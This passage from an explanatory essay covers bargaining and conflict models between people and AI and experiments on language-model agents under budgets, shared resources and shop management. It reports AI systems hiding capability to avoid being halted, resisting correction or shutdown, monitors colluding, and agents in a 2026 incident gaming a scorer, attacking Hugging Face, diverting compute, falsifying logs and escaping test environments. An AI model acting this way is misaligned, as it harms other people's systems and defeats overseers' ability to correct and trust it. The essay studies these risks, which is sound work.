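where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, s is 1 and people have everything, so their welfare is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 is 1.

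People get a share of the resources, and the AI gets the rest. The AI is fully productive if people's share is large enough to sustain human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise, its output falls to a fraction θ of what it would be. θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without people to 1 if it loses nothing when they stop working.

Suppose people need 10% of all resources to keep working, and an AI with all the resources and full productivity could make 100 million paperclips a day. If its independence is 0.5, it can make 50 million without people. If it gives them 20% of the resources, it makes 80 million, so both sides gain. It would give them up to half of all resources before it preferred to work alone.

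| Independence | Paperclips a day without people | Largest share the AI would give people | People's welfare with that share (100 before AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 million | 0.8 | 155 |
| 0.5 | 50 million | 0.5 | 145 |
| 0.8 | 80 million | 0.2 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 90 million | 0.1 | 62 |

With these numbers, exchange can leave both sides better off only if independence is below 0.8. In general, independence must be below 1 minus the larger of the share that restores people's earlier welfare and the share that sustains their work. This condition applies to an AI that doesn't care about people at all.

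The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition. If the AI became ten times as capable, it would make ten times as many paperclips both with people's help and without it, so it would still be willing to give up the same share. A superintelligence that depended on people could therefore be safer to deal with than a much less capable AI that didn't. Mohseni assumes that independence will rise with capability but doesn't prove it.

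As in the earlier examples of trade, even with comparative advantage, what people add has to be worth more than the resources they need.

### Who gets the gains

Even when an agreement could make both people and an AI better off than before, they may reach a different one. The AI might be more patient than people, act faster or be better at making binding threats. Mohseni calls these advantages bargaining power. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, people get only enough to keep them working, or what they would have if bargaining failed, whichever is better for them.

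In the example, a share of 0.1 keeps people working and gives them a welfare of 62. If they could get 80 without an agreement, the AI would have to match that. Either way, they end up below 100, even if the AI depends on them completely.

Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of parameter values in the model. In 62% of them, some division would have left both sides better off than without each other, but people and an uncaring AI agreed on such a division in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not estimates of how likely people are to do well. They do show that an AI's need for people isn't enough to make people prosperous.

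Competition among AIs could help people, because if several AIs wanted to work with them, each would raise its offer until it gained nothing from winning. In the example, however many AIs were bidding, people could get at most half of all resources if independence was 0.5, and at most a tenth if it was 0.9. Copies of one model, or AIs run by one company, might also refuse to bid against each other.

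Competition among people would weaken their bargaining position. If any of ten identical countries could supply the chips an AI needed, each would undercut the others until the supplier was no better off than if it had made no deal with the AI. The AI might therefore pay very little for chips even if it depended on them completely. Countries that supplied chips jointly would have much more leverage, but they might not share the gains with everyone else.

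In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence from people passes 0.92, even if the AI does not care about people at all. When independence is 0.5, the rest of the population is better off than before AI only if the AI cares about people a great deal. This gap results from the assumption that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. When Mohseni gave both groups the same bargaining power and the same amount to lose, the rest no longer needed the AI to care about people at 0.5.

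### Leverage without dependence

People would still have leverage over a fully independent AI if they could damage it. In Mohseni's model, the share of resources the AI would give up to avoid a conflict depends on how much of its potential output the conflict would destroy. In the worked example, people need more than 0.2 of all resources, so they must be able to destroy more than 0.2 of a fully independent AI's potential output. If the AI's independence is 0.9, they need to be able to destroy only a little over 0.1, because the AI would also lose 0.1 without their work.

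This protection weakens as the AI grows. Suppose a fully independent AI could make 100 million paperclips a day, and people could reduce that by 30 million by cutting power lines and bombing data centres. The AI would give people as much as 30% of resources to prevent this. If it grew until it could make a billion a day, and people could still reduce output by only 30 million, it would give them at most 3%. Their welfare would then be 22, on a scale where it was 100 before AI.

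The AI in this example would be better off if people didn't exist, so it would also have a reason to protect its data centres or disarm people. An AI that needs people's labour wouldn't have the same reason to remove them.

Mohseni looked to biology for unequal partnerships that last. The mitochondria that supply energy to human cells descend from separate organisms, and most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus. They survive because their hosts still need them. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do an essential job its mitochondrion had done, and then lost the mitochondrion. Domesticated animals have lasted too, but people control their reproduction, which is not the kind of partnership people hope to have with AI.

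### Rights that could make peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a legal way to make cooperation more valuable. Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that makes it. If an AI's goals matched the company's by only 40%, the company would want to replace it with one that matched by 80%. The AI couldn't achieve its goals after being shut down, so it would have a reason to resist. The police, and perhaps the army, would then help the company, which would give the AI a reason to disempower people in general.

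Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. The following illustrative numbers show what either side gets from each choice.

| | Other side stays peaceful | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | 50 | 0 |
| Attack | 60 | 20 |

Threatening the AI with punishment would make little difference, because it already expects a shutdown. Salib and Goldstein doubt that, as AIs became more capable, people could credibly promise to respect a right not to be shut down. Such a right also helps one side only at the other's expense.

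They propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. A company might then pay an AI in computing power for a cancer cure, and the AI could use that computing power for its own goal. No court could enforce a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, since the victim of a breach wouldn't be around to sue. But courts could enforce billions of small contracts, each of which would leave both sides a little better off.

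Suppose future trade is worth 40 to each side. Staying at peace is then worth 90, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner for 60. In the table, each side still does better by attacking if it expects an attack, so both would need some confidence that the other won't attack. Rights would also give an AI property to lose, so fines and other legal penalties would be effective.

The proposal works only if the AI gains enough from trade. In the example, trade has to be worth more than 10. If the AI could do nearly everything itself and trade was worth only 5, peace would give it 55 and attacking would give it 60.

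Salib and Goldstein accept a version of this limit, so they leave out the most capable AIs. They focus on AIs with "moderate power", which are strong enough to resist people but would risk losing an all-out conflict. They expect this range to be very wide because comparative advantage might keep people useful even to some superintelligent AIs.

Mohseni is less hopeful, because in his model the gains from trade shrink to zero as independence approaches 1. The proposal could also speed up the AI's move toward independence, since an AI that earned computing power through peaceful trade could use it to design the robots that would replace its trading partners. Salib and Goldstein consider the more general worry that AIs would use contract rights to gain power, but they argue that the incentives for peace would outweigh this risk.

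### When power is shifting

According to Mohseni, Goldstein argues that two familiar causes of war are unusually likely between humans and AI. One side may misjudge the other's strength, or a side that is growing stronger may be unable to make a credible promise.

Suppose people get 60 under their present agreement with an AI. If they let it become more capable, both sides could have much more, and the AI promises them 80. But nobody will be able to hold it to that promise, and people expect it to offer only 40 once it no longer needs them. So they stop its development while they still can, and both sides miss out even though neither has misunderstood anything or acted irrationally.

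People might halt AI development even when continuing could benefit both sides. Mohseni shows that they would do this less often if the AI cared about them enough, but that a moderate increase in how much it cares can make them do it more often. In one example, the AI becomes 50 times as capable between two periods, and Mohseni counted how often people would make this decision across many combinations of later independence and bargaining power.

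| Weight the AI gives to people's welfare, from 0 to 1 | Wasteful halts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | 0% |

An AI that gives people's welfare a weight of 0.8 offers them a much better agreement in the first period, so they then have more to lose if its next offer is worse.

A binding commitment by the AI would also prevent these halts, but the AI may later be clever enough to escape it. Mohseni therefore recommends building such commitments while people still have leverage, since the terms of a later commitment would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

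People also have to know how capable the AI has become. Suppose they will halt any AI they find to be highly capable, and continuing is worth 100 to the AI. If it loses 10 by hiding its ability and tests catch it 70% of the time, its expected gain from hiding is 20 (a 30% chance of 100, minus 10), so it hides. Tests would have to catch it more than 90% of the time to make honesty the better choice. Mohseni finds that an AI that cares about people may hide its ability too, because it also wants to continue. Catching an AI that has hidden its ability is therefore not evidence of misalignment in this model. He recommends against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

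### How much the AI would have to care

When an AI is fully independent of people and they can't damage it, exchange gives it no reason to leave them anything. People can then be better off than before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni calls the weight an AI gives to people's welfare its alignment, α, which runs from 0 if it cares only about its own goal to 1 if it cares only about people.

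Let κ be the AI's capability, or how much it can achieve with all the resources at full productivity. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, its alignment has to be greater than

κ/(κ + s/e),

where s is again the productivity of resources in human hands and e is about 2.718. Even with a more generous division of bargaining power, it has to be greater than κ/(κ + 0.63s). The table gives the results when s is 5.

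| AI's capability | Minimum alignment under any bargain | Minimum if the AI has nearly all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

A more capable AI gives up more paperclips for each unit of resources it leaves to people, so it has to care about people more to leave them any. The exact figures depend on the units used for paperclips and welfare, but in any units the minimum level of care required approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable.

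This result assumes that the AI's goal is insatiable. Mohseni also ran the model with goals whose value didn't increase with capability. In cases where the AI had high independence and bargaining power and people had a lot to lose from conflict, the median alignment needed was 0.984 for insatiable goals and 0.511 for the other goals.

Economic growth might help even if an AI's goal is insatiable. If AI makes resources more productive for people as fast as its own capability grows, the required alignment stops rising. It is 0.98 when capability is 100 and human productivity is 5, and stays there when both are ten times as high. But people need land, food and energy, and Mohseni doubts that technology can reduce those needs without limit. An AI with an open-ended goal, meanwhile, can use any resources it gets.

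An AI population would also have to stay aligned. Suppose aligned AIs leave people 20% of resources and misaligned ones leave them nothing. If AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned ones spread unless they can expect to lose at least 20% to sanctions. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and confiscate 30% of the resources of each one caught, the average loss is only 15%, so misaligned AIs still spread. If the monitors confiscate 50% instead, the average loss is 25% and the misaligned AIs die out.

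The same sanctions could fail if the monitors were AIs from this population. Misaligned monitors wouldn't report other misaligned AIs, so fewer monitors would report them as misalignment spread. With these numbers, misaligned AIs die out if they start below 20% of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population. His misaligned AIs keep everything, which should make them fairly easy to catch. Ely and Szentes's result suggests that an AI that gave people 19% instead of 20% would be much harder to sanction.

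### An AI that needs nothing from people

Barnett is more hopeful about an AI that no longer needs people, because it would have less reason to harm them. A human ruler may enslave people because he needs workers, but an AI with better machines would have no use for slaves. If it also had a limited goal, it could easily leave people enough to live well.

Mohseni agrees that people will be no worse off than before if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from them. But whether it can do so depends on what it wants rather than on whether it needs workers. A linear maximiser, which values each additional unit of resources as much as the last, would still want the land under miners' houses after it had replaced every miner. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger for an AI with a capped goal.

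People may also want to be able to correct the AI, and even an AI with a limited goal may object to that. Suppose its goal is 80% achieved under the present agreement, people with full control would correct it half the time, and they value control as much as consumption. In Mohseni's model, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power then accepts their control only if its alignment is at least 0.44. If they would always correct it, the minimum rises to 0.62. More effective oversight gives the AI more to lose, so it has to care about people more to accept it.

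## How present AI agents behave under budgets, prices and scarcity

The models in the earlier sections assume an AI that knows its goal and plans well. Today's AI agents, which are mostly language models that act through software tools, often do neither. Experiments can show whether they respect a target, a budget or a shared supply, and whether they change course when ignoring a limit starts to hurt them. The results are only weak evidence about a superintelligence. A more capable agent may no longer break limits because it loses track of its task, but it may also find ways around limits that today's agents respect only because they can't get past them.

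### Targets and diminishing returns

An AI with a capped goal has less reason to take everything. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models keep to such a goal when the instructions state it plainly. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each had ten trials of 100 steps.

In one task, the model had to hold a single quantity near a target while the quantity drifted at random. Both models mostly succeeded. When there were two quantities, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes let one of them run away. This is part of one GPT-4o mini trial:

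| Step | Amount the model added | Distance above the target |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 31 | 15 | 309 |
| 47 | 85 | 1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | 10,984 |

Every unit above the target took the model further from the goal in its instructions, whereas a linear maximiser would at least have been raising its own score. From step 31 onwards, the model mostly added five to the last large number it had given. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start to continue the pattern in its own recent actions instead of following its instructions, and that training may have left it with a habit of maximising. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a better memory for instructions might stop the model from continuing its own pattern but not from maximising out of habit.

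Another task had two goods with diminishing returns, so the best policy was to collect some of each. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first split ten units a step fairly evenly between the goods, but from the eleventh step it put all ten into the first. It finished with 1,076 units of the first good and 154 of the second. If the score for each good were the logarithm of its quantity, one more unit of the second would by then have added about seven times as much as one more unit of the first. A hint about the need for balance improved the results but did not prevent the failures.

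When the models had to harvest food that grew back, Claude 3.5 Haiku took so much that it slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o mini let the food reach its maximum and then took too little.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose call the failures systematic, but they published selected examples and no failure rates, and both models are now old. The trials still raise a problem for anyone who relies on satiation, because telling an AI to stop at a target is much easier than making sure it has a goal that is fully met there.

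### Sharing a supply that renews itself

Most real resources are shared, which gives each agent a reason to take more before the others do. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that puts copies of a language model in this position. In one version, they fish from the same lake. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, up to that limit. The stock collapses if it falls below five units. A run lasts at most 12 rounds.

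If five agents each take 10 units a round, the remaining 50 double to 100, and each agent collects 120 units over the whole run. If each takes 20 in the first round, they empty the lake and get only those 20 units. Piatti and colleagues found that all but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs.

Newer models can do much better when the agents are equals. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested eleven models in a similar game, with four copies of the same model sharing a pool worth $120, and ran each version of the game five times per model. In two versions, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. A "boss" can take at most $30, like everyone else, while a "king" can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table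 shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds for six of the models.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run with a boss and in none with a king. The main difference between these versions is that there is a limit on what the boss can take, so GPT-5 seems to have preserved the pool because of the enforced limit rather than its own restraint. But GPT-4o preserved the pool without the limit, and Borah reports that Gemini-3.1-Flash did too, so unequal power doesn't always lead to collapse.

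A king that empties the pool reduces its own earnings too. Each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Suppose the three others take $15 each, leaving $75. If the king also takes $15, it earns 20 and the pool recovers, so it can earn 240 over 12 rounds. If it takes all $75, it earns 25 and the game ends. By the formula from Thompson's model of taxing and stealing, an AI that expected the game to go on should avoid emptying the pool if its discount factor is at least 0.2, and very few goals would make an agent impatient enough to fall below that.

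The models that failed could often do the arithmetic. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions, but when it played the king, it typically took about 96% of what was left and ended the game after one round. Knowing how much can be taken sustainably is therefore not enough to restrain an agent. However, each version was run only five times, and the agents could not negotiate with a greedy king or punish it.

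In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which agents begin to overuse a resource. They ran 180 simulations with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. In each one, four copies of a model managed households with solar power for 24 rounds and drew on a shared energy reserve at night. The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own electricity supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for the whole group, but did not ask the agents to cooperate.

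The households together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a round from the reserve, which refilled fastest when it was half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept demand the same and changed how quickly the reserve could refill. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was, on average over ten runs.

| Most the reserve could regain in a round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
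|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

The agents overused the reserve only when it became too scarce to meet their needs, so they had no general tendency to take whatever was available. In the last row, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, although the shortage was small. Ignoring wear on the reserve, each household could have avoided the shortage by using about 0.46 kWh less a night, out of a demand of 10 kWh. The agents bought at least 93% of their emergency grid power in the second half of the run.

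Selfishness alone doesn't explain this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what selfish users would do at different levels of patience. They would preserve the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95 and drain it with 0.90. The agents' behaviour matched discount factors between about 0.90 and 0.92. The agents may have been impatient, but they may also have planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve refilled. With more computation for reasoning, Gemini's average shortfall dropped from 46% to 10%, but the other two models didn't improve.

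This experiment provides little evidence about how agents respond to prices, because energy from the reserve was free. Each agent could see the reserve falling, but it didn't have to pay more as energy became scarce. A rising price would have given each household an immediate reason to use less. The agents also couldn't communicate or make rules, which is how human communities often protect a shared resource.

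### Agents that run a shop

Running a shop exposes an agent to prices, bills and possible bankruptcy, which is market feedback that these simulations leave out. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed it well in its best run. In its shortest run, the model failed to get its stock into the machine, concluded that the business had collapsed, and sent out a formal notice of closure. The simulation kept charging it fees, a sign that the business was still open and needed something to sell, but the model complained that the charges were unauthorised.

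Losses can correct an agent only if it understands what caused them. Agents may not always have trouble with this, but they still had some in 2026. In *AutoVend* (2026), five language-model agents each ran a network of vending machines, where every restocking trip cost money. Four did worse than a simple set of stock-control rules. An owner who compared the results would choose the rules, so competition could easily remove these agents. Their poor results show up in the accounts, unlike the tiny deviations that escape inspection in Ely and Szentes's model.

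The AI company Anthropic tried the same idea with real goods in Project Vend. It worked with Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, to put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where the agent chose the stock and set the prices. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, the agent lost money anyway, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value.

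The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, better tools and more locations, including New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Losses may have helped correct the business, but they seem to have done so largely through its owner, Anthropic, which replaced the model and kept changing the system around it. The improvement therefore doesn't show that an agent learned from losing money. It also doesn't show which change helped, because Anthropic made several at once and had no unchanged shop for comparison.

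The shopkeeper's main fault was also very different from a paperclip maker's. The Decoder says that the agent could still be manipulated even in the second phase, and that such agents are often too friendly to be good at business. An agent that gives away tungsten cubes is bad for its owner, but it isn't trying to accumulate resources. These results are therefore poor evidence that profit and loss would restrain an AI that wanted more resources than its owner did.

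How well a budget restrains an agent depends on who enforces it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), where Claude agents bargained over real goods, one agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned that its owner had let it spend up to $5. It obeyed the limit, but it had little reason to exceed it. Agents often ignore limits in harder cases. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models on simulated economic tasks and found that they violated constraints in 8.5% to 40.6% of cases. GLM-5 had the lowest rate, GPT-5.4 was next at 10.7%, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, had the highest. A payment system that declined any purchase over $5 would enforce the limit even if the agent forgot it, as long as the agent had no other way to pay.

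### The attack on Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. METR evaluates AI systems and their risks. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

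OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data from a target system. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some that had been given impossible tasks set up the shared message board while looking for ways to cheat. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers. But they believed the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had found its answer improperly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that second check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had.

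The agents were gaming a test, and their goal had a limit because an agent can do no more than pass. They behaved like the AI in Bostrom's example, which has made its million paperclips but keeps building machines to recount them. They spent days trying to remove any remaining doubt about whether they would pass, and harmed another company in the process. This is evidence that an agent with a limited goal may use other people's systems without permission, but much weaker evidence that agents want unlimited resources. The better internet access that Cotra described was probably useful to them mostly as a way to pass.

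The incident also involved diversion, meaning an AI's use of its owner's computing capacity for a task the owner did not authorise. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents divided these into smaller jobs. Some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. OpenAI paid for the computing, so the agents had little reason to care what it cost. METR doesn't suggest that a rising bill stopped them. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at about the same time.

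The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found some successful falsification in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated, all of it on a small scale. People can't reliably punish or reward an agent that can edit the evidence, so falsification can weaken any restraint that depends on inspection, including the sanctions in Mohseni's model and the rewards in Lo and Zhao's.

METR's investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and their data missed a small part of the activity. The agents on the message board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, and many had an unusual reason to cheat because their tasks were impossible. The case shows that agents can behave this way under such pressure, but not how often they would in ordinary work.

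According to The Decoder, an earlier METR report documented 44 similar incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents escaped from closed test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, made up results and tried to cover their tracks. Escaping or taking extra permissions gives an agent more access, which making up results does not. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face sought access in order to appear successful, so even the number of escapes would not be enough to tell how many agents wanted resources for anything beyond their current task.
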